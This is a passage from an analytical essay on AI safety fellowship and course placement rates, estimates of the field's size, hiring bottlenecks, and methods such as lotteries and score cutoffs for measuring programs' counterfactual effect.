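| Nine fellowships, *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* | About 80% | 647 LinkedIn profiles | Varies | The author's judgment | A third to a half of alumni |
| SPAR admissions, spring 2026 | About 17% | About 2,400 applicants | None | Accepted as a mentee | Approximate totals |
| MATS admissions, summer 2026 | 5.7% | 2,203 applicants | None | Offered a place | All applicants |

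Few of these rates are comparable. GovAI and TARA both report about 60% after a year, but TARA's figure includes graduates who went on to SPAR, while GovAI's includes only people in longer-term governance roles. ARENA's figure is lower, at 15%, but ARENA asked on the last day of the course, and at least half the jobs it counted were secured before the course began. Comparisons within one program are safer if its questions stayed the same.

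BlueDot's 36% and MATS's 80% are the best pair to compare, because both use a broad definition of safety work and most people had a year or more to find it. BlueDot's figure is a share of people offered a place, while MATS's is a share of alumni. This difference matters little if most people accept MATS's offers, as the 126 offers for 120 places in summer 2026 suggest. The 44-point gap is hard to explain by definitions alone, so a larger share of MATS fellows probably reaches the field. MATS admits people who are already much closer to a job, so the gap doesn't show that it teaches better.

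A rate can also lose its context when someone repeats it. Longterm Wiki's overview of field-building lists "37% work full-time in AI safety" as the conversion rate of training programs, citing BlueDot's analysis of its 2022 cohort. The figure comes from a single reading course, and 30% of its participants were already in the field or planning to enter it.

### Multiplying the stages

Multiplying the rates for each stage doesn't give a valid figure for the whole pipeline. A 17% chance of getting into SPAR, a 5.7% chance at MATS and an 80% chance of safety work afterwards multiply to 0.8%, or eight people for every 1,000 who apply to SPAR. BlueDot's introductory course comes before SPAR, so its rate should be even lower if multiplying were valid. But BlueDot found 36% of its 2022 cohort in the field, which is about 45 times the multiplied rate.

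Multiplication works only with conditional probabilities, where each rate describes people who have passed the stage before:

P(SPAR, MATS and job) = P(SPAR) × P(MATS | SPAR) × P(job | SPAR and MATS)

The vertical bar means "given". The second term is the chance that someone who has done SPAR gets into MATS. The 5.7% is the rate for all MATS applicants, whether or not they had done SPAR.

Even with the right figure, multiplying the rates would give only the share of people who reach the field by this exact route. The share who reach it at all is the sum over every route, and the other routes can add many people. Suppose that 1,000 people apply to SPAR and 170 get in. Over the next few years, those 170 apply to several fellowships, some more than once, and 30% eventually get into one. That makes 51 fellows, and if 80% of them find work in safety, 41 people enter the field. If 5% of the 830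 whom SPAR rejected also get into a fellowship, and 80% of those find work, that adds 33 more. If 5% of the people who never get a fellowship enter through a PhD or a direct hire, that adds another 45. The total is 119, or 12% of those who applied, even though SPAR still accepts 17%, MATS could still accept 5.7% and 80% of fellows still find work. The 30% and the two 5% figures are invented, but none is implausibly high. Multiplying the rates would also count yeedrag as a drop-off after the rejection from MATS, despite offers from two other fellowships.

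The rates also come from different years. SPAR did not exist when BlueDot's 2022 cohort began the course, and MATS accepted 33% of its applicants that summer. For someone who applied to MATS straight from the course, the same calculation gives 33% × 80%, or 26%. SPAR's 2,400 applicants also may not include the same share of people who already worked in the field or planned to.

### The size of the field

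Applying the 36% to everyone BlueDot has taught gives a figure that is far too high. BlueDot has more than 10,000 alumni, so more than 3,600 of them would now work in AI safety. But BlueDot says on its homepage that "only a few thousand people" are working to make AI go well. Nearly all of them would have to be BlueDot alumni, which is implausible because some joined the field before BlueDot existed.

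The most detailed headcount is by Stephen McAleese, who estimated in September 2025 that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, roughly 600 on technical research and 500 on governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. McAleese listed organisations that focus on safety, or have a team that does, and estimated the size of each from its staff page, LinkedIn and published research. The count therefore omits many academics who work on safety problems in departments that don't use the label. Several readers thought it too low. One, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, said the center had about 18 technical staff, compared with McAleese's figure of 10. Another noticed that each update had raised the figures for earlier years, and inferred that the count might be missing between a third and a half of technical researchers. Correcting for that would raise the total to between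 1,400 and 1,700. Some entries are too high. McAleese counted 25 people at a Cambridge research centre where, according to a member of staff, perhaps a quarter of the work is relevant.

Olson's Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026) suggests that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people. Her estimate draws on how the AI companies are staffed, so it presumably leaves out most of the nonprofits and government bodies on McAleese's list.

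If the field has grown by 25% since McAleese's count, it now has between about 1,400 and 2,100 people. Even if all of them had taken a BlueDot course, they would make up only 14 to 21% of BlueDot's alumni. If half of them had, they would make up 7 to 11%, which fits BlueDot's statement that "100s" of the people it has trained are working on making AI go well. BlueDot's figure of 25% could still be right for "impactful roles", but only if many of those roles are outside AI safety as McAleese defines it. The same is true of BlueDot's claim in 2025 that around 1,000 of its alumni had high-impact jobs, because McAleese found only about 1,100 people in the entire field that year.

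This check casts some doubt even on the 2022 figure. The 123 people BlueDot found in early 2024 would have been 31% of the field at its 2022 size, which McAleese estimated at 400 people, or 11% at its 2025 size. One reading course could conceivably have supplied that large a share, since it was one of the few ways into the field at the time. More likely, BlueDot's "safety-motivated work" includes people McAleese leaves out, such as PhD students.

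The fellowship figures have a similar problem. Żurek, who studies the field's talent pipelines, expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026. If 80% of them went into safety work, the rate MATS reports for its older alumni, the field would gain 1,600 to 2,000 people in a year, more than McAleese counted in the whole field. Some people finish two fellowships and would be counted twice, and some are students who won't look for work for years. Still, the 80% rate can hardly apply to everyone who finishes a fellowship now.

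### Growth in applicants and in jobs

The growth rates Kidd gave in the Cognitive Revolution interview point to the same mismatch. He said the field was growing by about 25% a year, a figure he took from McAleese, while applications to MATS were growing by 40% to 70%. He believed applications to BlueDot were growing by something like 370% a year, which he attributed to its marketing and thought could not last.

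Take applicants growing 1.5 times a year and job openings growing 1.25 times. Each year the number of openings per applicant is multiplied by 1.25 ÷ 1.5, or five sixths, so it falls by a sixth. Starting from 1,000 applicants and 100 openings:

| Year | Applicants | Openings | Openings per 100 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 1,500 | 125 | 8.3 |
| 2 | 2,250 | 156 | 6.9 |
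| 3 | 3,375 | 195 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 5,063 | 244 | 4.8 |

After four years, an applicant's chance of getting a job has more than halved, even though the number of openings has more than doubled. The chance falls by 11% a year if the number of applicants grows by 40% a year, and by 26% if it grows by 70%.

The 25% growth rate is uncertain because McAleese's historical curve gives each organisation its present headcount for every year since its founding. It shows Google DeepMind with 30 safety researchers in 2010, for example. This inflates the early years and makes growth look too slow. McAleese's two headcounts, 400 in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, imply growth of about 40% a year, though part of that increase comes from adding organisations that the first count missed. If jobs grow by 40% a year and applicants by the 37% estimated from MATS's own counts, an applicant's chances hardly change.

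Applications to MATS are also an imperfect measure of how many people want jobs, because people are applying to more programs and MATS has begun to advertise. The number of new posts, the other side of the ratio, depends on the field's growth rate as well as its size. A field of 1,100 that grows by 25% adds 275 posts. If growth slows to 20% the next year, the field of 1,375 again adds 275.

Job advertisements don't show steady growth either. According to 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025), the number of AI-related jobs on its board rose throughout 2023, levelled off in 2024 and reached a record in January 2025. The board lists jobs that the organisation thinks could help reduce risks from AI.

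### Openings and applicants in 2026

Żurek (2026), in *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, analysed three years of postings on that board, up to March 2026. They came from 540 organisations and averaged about 1,200 a year. This annual number is several times the field's yearly growth on McAleese's figures, partly because employers also advertise to replace people who leave, and partly because the board covers a wider field. Almost a fifth of the postings called for information security skills, as did nearly half of those at the AI companies.

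Research skills were the most common requirement, appearing in 1,571 postings, or about 520 a year. With 2,000 to 2,500 people finishing research fellowships, there are four or five new graduates for each research posting, not counting experienced researchers and people still looking from the year before. The true ratio could be better, since one posting may be for several hires and employers fill some jobs without advertising, or worse, since many of these jobs are not for beginners.

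AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) tried to measure how many AI safety jobs are open to beginners. On 17 June 2026 it found 69 open roles at eight safety organisations, taken directly from their hiring systems. About four roles (6%) were marked as junior in the title or asked for two years' experience or less, while 46% had senior titles. Some of the remaining 48% may have been open to beginners too, so 6% is a minimum. If all of them were, the share would be 54%. Eleven roles stated how much experience they required, and the median was four years, which suggests that the true share is well below 54%.

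*New talent is coming to AI safety*, which draws on 25 interviews with hiring staff and with experienced professionals trying to enter the field, reports hundreds of applications for single roles and 670 for one special projects position. It also reports that roles still stay open for months. A commenter on *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* estimates 300 to 500 applicants per position, and argues that an employer who can pick the very best will turn away many others who are nearly as good. Some of those people eventually need a job and find one in another field.

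As with fellowships, these figures overstate the competition because each person applies for many jobs. Some applications are also hardly serious. Recruiters described CVs tailored too closely to the advertisement to be authentic, and applicants who could not discuss their listed experience on a call. Nobody appears to have counted how many different people are looking for work in the field.

### Why organisations with money hire few juniors

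In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders to find out what was stopping well-funded employers with hundreds of applicants from hiring more of them. The main obstacle at technical organisations was a shortage of senior researchers who could supervise newcomers.

A senior researcher can guide only so many people before the quality of supervision suffers. If an organisation has four senior researchers and each can supervise three juniors, it has room for 12 juniors, however much money it has. To grow further, it must find another supervisor or hire people who need little supervision. The employers MATS interviewed mostly want the latter, people who can choose a research direction and work independently from the start. Some larger organisations had the capacity to take on more people, but internal rules on headcount prevented them.

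Because a bad hire uses up scarce supervision, employers rely most on having worked with a candidate, or on a recommendation from someone they trust who has. They give this more weight than credentials, interviews or even publications. A fellowship lets a mentor observe someone for months, which helps explain why Anthropic and the Astra hosts hire their own fellows. But interviewees said that three months is often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. Some wanted four-week trials instead, which would let them assess four or five times as many people, though less research would get done.

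Fellowships are a poorer route to some jobs at frontier AI companies. The companies separate safety research from building safety measures into their products, and they fill the product safety roles largely with engineers they already employ. That work takes years of industry experience, and people can't learn it outside the companies.

Interviewees also expected that, because of AI, their organisations would need fewer juniors within two to five years to carry out technical work that others have planned. Experienced engineers notice when an AI agent has written badly designed code, while junior ones often accept it. If the interviewees are right, junior jobs will grow more slowly than the field, and the conversion rates of earlier cohorts will overstate those of new ones. Forecasts like this deserve some caution. When a commenter asked how well the 2024 version of the study had held up,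 MATS replied that it had not specifically checked, though its impression was that the main categories of researcher still applied.

MATS describes the study as a synthesis of impressions and does not report how many of the 23 people held each view. It also has an interest in concluding that fellowships are an important hiring route. The central finding has some support from BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, which found that employers want people who can lead work independently and "hit the ground running". BlueDot also trains people for the field, so it is not disinterested either, but the two organisations serve rather different people.

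### Whether strong candidates always find work

Kidd is more optimistic than these interviews might suggest. He told the Cognitive Revolution that the strongest candidates will always be able to find work in AI safety. He said Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling each year and the nonprofit FAR.AI was doubling. Hiring managers tell him that they have the money to hire and need more people, but that applicants fall short of their standard.

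The survey results in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) are encouraging for a wider group. Several of the 38 leaders surveyed thought talent, or one to three years of relevant experience, could be enough to get hired if combined with just a BlueDot course or a fellowship. They excluded technical research, which most of the fellowships train people for. They also did not say how often people with these qualifications get hired. Barnes mentions more than 300 open safety roles on the 80,000 Hours board.

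Nick (2026) gives a gloomier view from the job-seeker's side in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, arguing that each new role seems to attract hundreds of people with excellent credentials, so employers can already fill the posts that matter. This impression comes from conversations and forum posts, and people who found work quickly have less reason to write about their search.

Kidd's claim is probably true, but it is compatible with almost any conversion rate. If employers hire anyone, the best candidates will tend to have jobs, whether they are half of all applicants or one in a hundred. The claim also provides little information about people just below the standard, and Kidd warns that finishing MATS without a strong piece of research is often not enough.

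He and the discouraged applicants disagree about what limits hiring. Better training leads to more hires if employers will take everyone who meets a fixed standard. If employers have a fixed number of places, it mostly raises the standard, and some of the jobs one program's applicants get would otherwise have gone to another's. The shortage of supervisors suggests that places are fixed, at least in the short run. The limit is flexible, though. Kidd mentions, for example, a manager on Anthropic's alignment science team with 18 direct reports.

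*New talent is coming to AI safety* contains evidence for both. One hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people per round who looked ready to advance, far more than anyone could hire for one post. Elsewhere, candidates with impressive CVs did badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. Some employers would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person. One applicant went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team.

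Seven of the 18 experienced professionals in those interviews could no longer justify continuing. Most of the 18 had come forward after reading an earlier article on the pipeline's problems, so they are probably more frustrated than the average applicant. But they averaged about 15 years of professional experience, and at least three had left stable, well-paid jobs to make the move.

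## How many would have entered the field anyway

If the strongest candidates nearly always find work in AI safety, as Kidd believes, a program can reach a high placement rate simply by admitting them. MATS offers places to about 6% of its applicants, and it looks for the research experience and references that employers also want. Some of its participants would have found safety jobs without MATS, but their jobs still count towards its placement rate.

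Two invented programs, each with 100 participants, show how far the placement rate and the counterfactual effect can diverge:

| | Selective fellowship | Open course |
|---|---|---|
| In safety work two years later | 80 | 20 |
| Would have been in safety work without the program | 75 | 5 |
| Counterfactual effect | 5 | 15 |

The course brings in three times as many people who would not otherwise have entered the field, although the fellowship's placement rate is four times as high. The fellowship could raise its placement rate and still have less effect. If it admitted stronger applicants, and 90 of them entered the field but 88 would have done so anyway, its effect would fall from five people to two.

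The middle row can only come from studying other people, and rejected applicants are the obvious choice. But a program rejects people for a reason, so a simple comparison combines two things:

observed gap = counterfactual effect + selection gap

The selection gap is the difference between the percentages of admitted and rejected applicants who would have entered the field if nobody had attended. If 40% of the fellowship's rejected applicants entered the field, the observed gap would be 40 percentage points, with 5 due to the fellowship's effect and 35 due to selection.

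### Asking alumni, and other methods in use

The review that criticised BlueDot's 25% figure also found that none of the 17 programs it covered had published a comparison group. The programs that discussed what participants would have done otherwise relied on participants' own accounts. MATS, for example, asked alumni how the program had helped.

Asking alumni what they would have done without the program assumes that they know. Their answers probably overstate the program's effect, because alumni are often grateful and may realise that the program will show the results to funders. They can also understate it, since people like to credit their own ability and may never learn that a mentor's recommendation got them an interview. Even an accurate answer can be hard to interpret. About 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. The reviewer thought people this motivated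 would probably have entered the field anyway, but they may have been willing to go unpaid because they thought they needed the program to get in.

Impact Academy ran Future Academy, a six-month course on high-impact careers for people new to effective altruism, in 2022–23. In Impact Academy's *Future Academy Impact Evaluation and Retrospective*, staff scored each fellow's expected career contribution before and after the course, then multiplied the change by the share of it they thought the course had caused. In their example, a fellow moves from 2 to 10 and the course gets 10% of the credit:

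(10 − 2) × 0.1 = 0.8

The next option on their scale was 50%, which would give 4. The result is therefore five times as high if staff think the course "substantially" rather than "somewhat" caused the change, and nobody can check which is right.

BlueDot instead used participants' plans when they started the course, and credited the course with the 20 of 105 newcomers who had not intended to work in the field. That figure could be too low, because some of the other 85 might have given up without the course, or too high, because some of the 20 might have entered the field anyway. Arb's filter for AI Safety Camp alumni has the same weakness, though it uses research experience instead of plans.

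In its eighth cohort, ARENA counted two hiring processes that began because of the course. This count may include people who would have found other safety jobs anyway, but it leaves out any job that the course leads to months later. For a five-week course, leaving out later jobs is probably the larger error.

### Entering sooner

A program can also bring forward the careers of people who would have entered anyway. Suppose all 80 of the selective fellowship's successful participants start work as soon as it ends, but without it 75 would have started a year later and 5 would never have started. Researchers would find an effect of 80 people after six months but only 5 after two years.

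Over ten years, the five additional people contribute 50 years of work and the earlier start contributes 75. If only the next three years matter, the additional people contribute 15 years and the earlier start still contributes 75. Kidd describes MATS's main goal as getting talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and expects artificial general intelligence within a few years. If that expectation is right, speed matters more than the number of extra people.

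Measuring whether a program helps people enter the field sooner requires a comparison group, just as measuring its effect on placement does. A program could record when each participant and each rejected applicant first started a safety job, then compare the share of each group that had done so after six months, one year and two years. A gap that closes would suggest that the program mainly brought careers forward, while a lasting gap would suggest that it added people to the field.

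### Programs that followed rejected applicants

No AI safety program appears to have published a follow-up of its rejected applicants, but two programs connected to effective altruism have done so.

Impact Academy surveyed the 30 strongest applicants it had rejected, excluding those already highly engaged in effective altruism, and offered each a $20 gift card. Of the 14 who replied, 71% said they had changed their careers in a way that would do more good, compared with 92% of fellows. Depending on how the other 16 would have answered, the share among all 30 could be anywhere from 33% to 87%.

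Impact Academy also reported that the rejected applicants' career score was about 40% lower than the fellows', which slightly overstates the gap. The fellows' total appears to cover all 25 people who started, but staff scaled the rejected applicants' total up to only 21 people and made a small error in the scaling. Per person, the scores were about 3.2 for fellows and 2.1 for rejected applicants, which is a third lower.

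The 1.1-point difference matches the average effect that staff had estimated by guessing their share of the credit, but the match may well be luck. If two more of the 14 rejected applicants had received the top score of 10, the rejected group would have scored higher. Staff also knew which group each person was in, and they scored the rejected applicants more quickly, mainly by searching survey answers for relevant keywords and looking up the four most promising people on LinkedIn. They had no starting scores for this group, so they could not tell how much of the gap had existed before the course.

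Four of the 14 had done something similar to Future Academy instead, such as another fellowship. Comparing these four with the fellows shows Future Academy's advantage over the alternatives, which is smaller than its advantage over doing nothing. An AI safety fellowship would have the same problem, because many people it rejects get into another one.

Leaf, which runs programs for teenagers on how to do good with their careers, compared accepted and narrowly rejected applicants to its 2023 residential fellowship. It followed both groups for three months and adjusted statistically for differences between them. Leaf's *Lessons from two years of talent search pilots* reports some positive changes, but fewer than the cost seemed to justify, and calls the results disappointing. Leaf then made residential programs a much lower priority.

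Three months is too short to learn much about the careers of people who are still at school, but the comparison led Leaf to expand its online courses instead. Leaf did so partly because most participants reported changing their career plans. In Impact Academy's survey, most rejected applicants also reported changes, so such reports may not show that a program caused them.

People Lab, a research group at Harvard, found that finalists for public-sector fellowships who did not take part were more likely than fellows to work later in universities, consulting, software or banking. It concludes that fellowships can help governments recruit and keep people. However, some finalists may have turned down a place because they preferred a private-sector job, which could explain part of the difference.

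Yale's effective altruism group thought that applicants might lose interest because it had turned them down. If so, comparing them with accepted applicants would count the harm of rejection as a benefit of the program. The group had also found no correlation between accepted applicants' scores and how engaged they later became, and one autumn it admitted everyone it interviewed. This avoided the harm of rejection but left no comparison group.

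### Randomised trials

A lottery solves the selection problem because, on average, winners and losers differ only in whether they got a place. The example closest to AI safety training comes from Animal Advocacy Careers, which helps people find effective work on behalf of animals. Its *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* describes two preregistered trials. Staff invited 161 of 321 applicants to a nine-week online course in one trial, and 68 of 134 to a one-hour advice call in the other. Everyone else received an apology saying the service was not available to them.

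Six months after people applied, those invited to either service scored higher on most measures of career progress, though their attitudes had hardly changed. Animal Advocacy Careers calls this tentative evidence that both services work. The analysis included everyone invited who gave usable answers, even if they did not finish. This is the right approach because people who finish a course are more motivated than those who quit, but it dilutes the measured effect, since only 42 of the 161 people invited to the course completed all of it.

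The main weakness was that more people in the control groups failed to answer the final survey. A lottery makes two groups similar at the start, but they may not stay similar if different kinds of people drop out of each. When the research organisation Rethink Priorities reanalysed the data by other methods, it found effects of similar size, none statistically significant. Staff also looked up participants' jobs on LinkedIn 7.5 to 13 months after they applied, which avoids relying on survey answers. The results again favoured the services, though the ratings were subjective and many people had not yet had time to change jobs.

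The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning skills at short workshops, ran a much smaller trial in 2012. It admitted 15 people at random and used 17 others as a control group. A year later, it found no clear improvement in income, happiness or exercise, but it found gains in emotional stability and in people's confidence that they could solve problems. With groups this small, chance alone could produce a difference of about 35 percentage points in a job placement rate, so CFAR could only have detected very large effects.

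CFAR's next study had no control group. Keys explains in *2015 Longitudinal Study* that a trial would have been expensive, because CFAR would have had to find people who wanted to attend and then keep them away for a year. Instead, CFAR surveyed participants before a workshop and again about a year later, and 135 of 196 people answered both times. They were happier and more satisfied with their work afterwards, but Keys acknowledges that people may improve over a year without a workshop. People may also sign up when life is going unusually badly, and then things would probably have got better anyway. The same could be true of someone who applies to an AI safety course after losing a job.

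A larger trial outside effective altruism suggests how much difference a good program can make. Researchers randomised admission to a scheme in which experienced technology workers mentored people looking for technology jobs. Within four months, 42% of those admitted had found one, compared with 29% of those turned away. The program therefore raised the rate by 13 percentage points, less than a third of the effect readers might infer if they saw only the 42%. The difference did not shrink over 12 months, so the mentoring did more than help people find jobs a few weeks sooner.

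### Score cutoffs and the MATS waiting list

Programs unwilling to hold a lottery could compare applicants just above and just below an admissions cutoff. If the cutoff is 80, the difference between a score of 79 and one of 81 is mostly noise, so the two groups should be nearly alike. If the share who later work in AI safety jumps at the cutoff, the program probably caused the jump. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

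A cutoff rarely determines attendance completely, because some people above it decline and some below it get in by another route. Researchers correct for this by dividing the jump in the outcome at the cutoff by the jump in attendance. Suppose 70% of people just above the cutoff attend and 59% later work in the field, while just below it 10% attend and 50% later work in the field. The effect of attending is then (59 − 50) ÷ (70 − 10), or 15 percentage points. This is the effect on borderline applicants, and it may differ for the strongest ones.

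Comparing applicants just above and just below MATS's composite-score cutoff would not show how many would have entered the field anyway. Clearing the cutoff only meant that mentors would consider the application. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that no stream ranked any of the 14 lowest-scoring applicants on the empirical track who had advanced in the normal way. Almost nobody just above or just below the cutoff joined the program, so there is no jump in attendance from which to estimate the program's effect. MATS also let some people through on other grounds. Streams ranked 5 of the 14 applicants who advanced because of their coding-test results, and 8 of the 14 trainees of the mentor Neel Nanda who had scored below the cutoff.

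The mentors' ranked lists offer a better comparison. In summer 2026, MATS made offers to 126 people and waitlisted another 63 whom at least one stream had ranked. If a share *p* of each group ends up in safety work, the 95% margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/126 + *p*(1 − *p*)/63)

With *p* at 60%, the margin is about 15 percentage points. An effect of 13 points, like that of the technology mentoring scheme, could easily go undetected. The true effect would have to be about 21 points for MATS to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If a tenth of each group could not be traced, the estimate could be off by up to another 10 points in either direction. Combining four rounds of this size would halve the margin to about 7 points, and MATS now runs three rounds a year.

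The two groups also differ by design, because streams made offers to the people they ranked highest. If those people would have done better anyway, the comparison overstates the effect of MATS. Comparing people within each stream's list would help, since someone who missed out after being ranked third by a mentor with two places may be stronger than someone who got an offer after being ranked third by a team with six. The comparison could also understate the effect, because waitlisted applicants are strong candidates for Astra, Anthropic's fellowship or a later round of MATS. If any of them took a place that someone else declined, researchers would have to group people by whether they were originally offered a place and allow for the crossover.

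A lottery for the last places would make the comparison fair by removing the difference in ranking. MATS could, for example, make 90 offers and draw lots for the other 36 among the remaining 99 people on the lists. With 36 winners and 63 losers, however, the margin of error for a single round would grow to about 20 percentage points. For a smaller program, such as a bootcamp that compared 30 participants with 30 near misses, it would be 25 points, so most programs could learn something useful only by pooling their results.

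### Why programs have not done this

Kidd does not think a randomised round of MATS would be worth running. Mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and MATS cannot make them accept others. Even slightly weaker fellows would waste the best mentors' time, which he considers much scarcer than good fellows. He adds that the most important results, such as new organisations and leading roles, take 6 to 18 months to appear, and he believes every cohort counts because little time is left.

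These are reasonable objections to a lottery, but they do not apply to looking up people MATS has already rejected. Looking them up would not change any admissions decisions, and for earlier cohorts the 18 months have already passed. The scarcity of mentors that Kidd describes also makes it more valuable to know how much the program changes what fellows go on to do. If it changes little, their mentors could be using that time for their own research.

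Kidd also argues that the best applicants would skip MATS if they had a better option, since it pays less and is less prestigious than a job at a leading safety organisation. This is some evidence that few fellows had an offer of such a job when they joined. It does not show how many would have received one in the next six months.

Others worry that it is unfair to turn someone away from an important opportunity by chance, especially if they were the best applicant. Restricting the lottery to borderline places would keep the best applicants from being rejected by chance, and organisers could explain the rules before people apply. A lottery may even be fairer than claiming to know which of two nearly identical applicants is better. MATS has little basis for such a claim, since application data explained only a modest part of how mentors later rated its fellows.

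Someone who has assessed hundreds of applications for programs such as ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, objected that comparing borderline applicants would not measure what a course does for its best participants. They run a course of 15 mainly for the best three, who may achieve more than the other 12 combined. The reviewer replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to enter the field without help, so the effect on them may be small. Either could be right, and even a few months' advantage could be worth a great deal if someone later founds an important organisation. The comparison is still useful to a funder deciding whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, because the extra ten people would be borderline applicants.

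Following up with rejected applicants should cost little. Programs already have their names, contact details and usually scores, and researchers can find many outcomes online. One commenter suggested paying each rejected applicant $50 to complete a survey, which would come to $3,150 for MATS's 63 waitlisted applicants. Privacy is a more serious obstacle, because people supplied their data to apply for a place. Programs could ask future applicants for permission on the form, but would need either fresh consent or a documented legal basis to study earlier ones. They should also publish the method before looking at the results, so they cannot quietly drop an unflattering study.

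According to Kidd, Coefficient Giving has carried out several detailed investigations of MATS's impact but has not released them. Other programs and donors therefore cannot learn from them. Kidd suspects that the funder's staff are better placed than outside evaluators to judge which research matters. A critic replied that choosing the best available grant is a different task from measuring what a program caused. ML4Good published its own impact assessment after the review appeared, and aims to add a comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants for its next cohort.

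Even a perfect trial would measure only what happened to the applicants. Suppose a program places 15 people who would not otherwise have entered the field, but in ten cases the employer would have hired someone else equally good. The field then gains five people, plus any time the program saved employers on recruiting. The difference matters a great deal if a shortage of supervisors limits the number of jobs. Programs could investigate by asking each hiring manager whom they would have hired if the alumnus had not applied.
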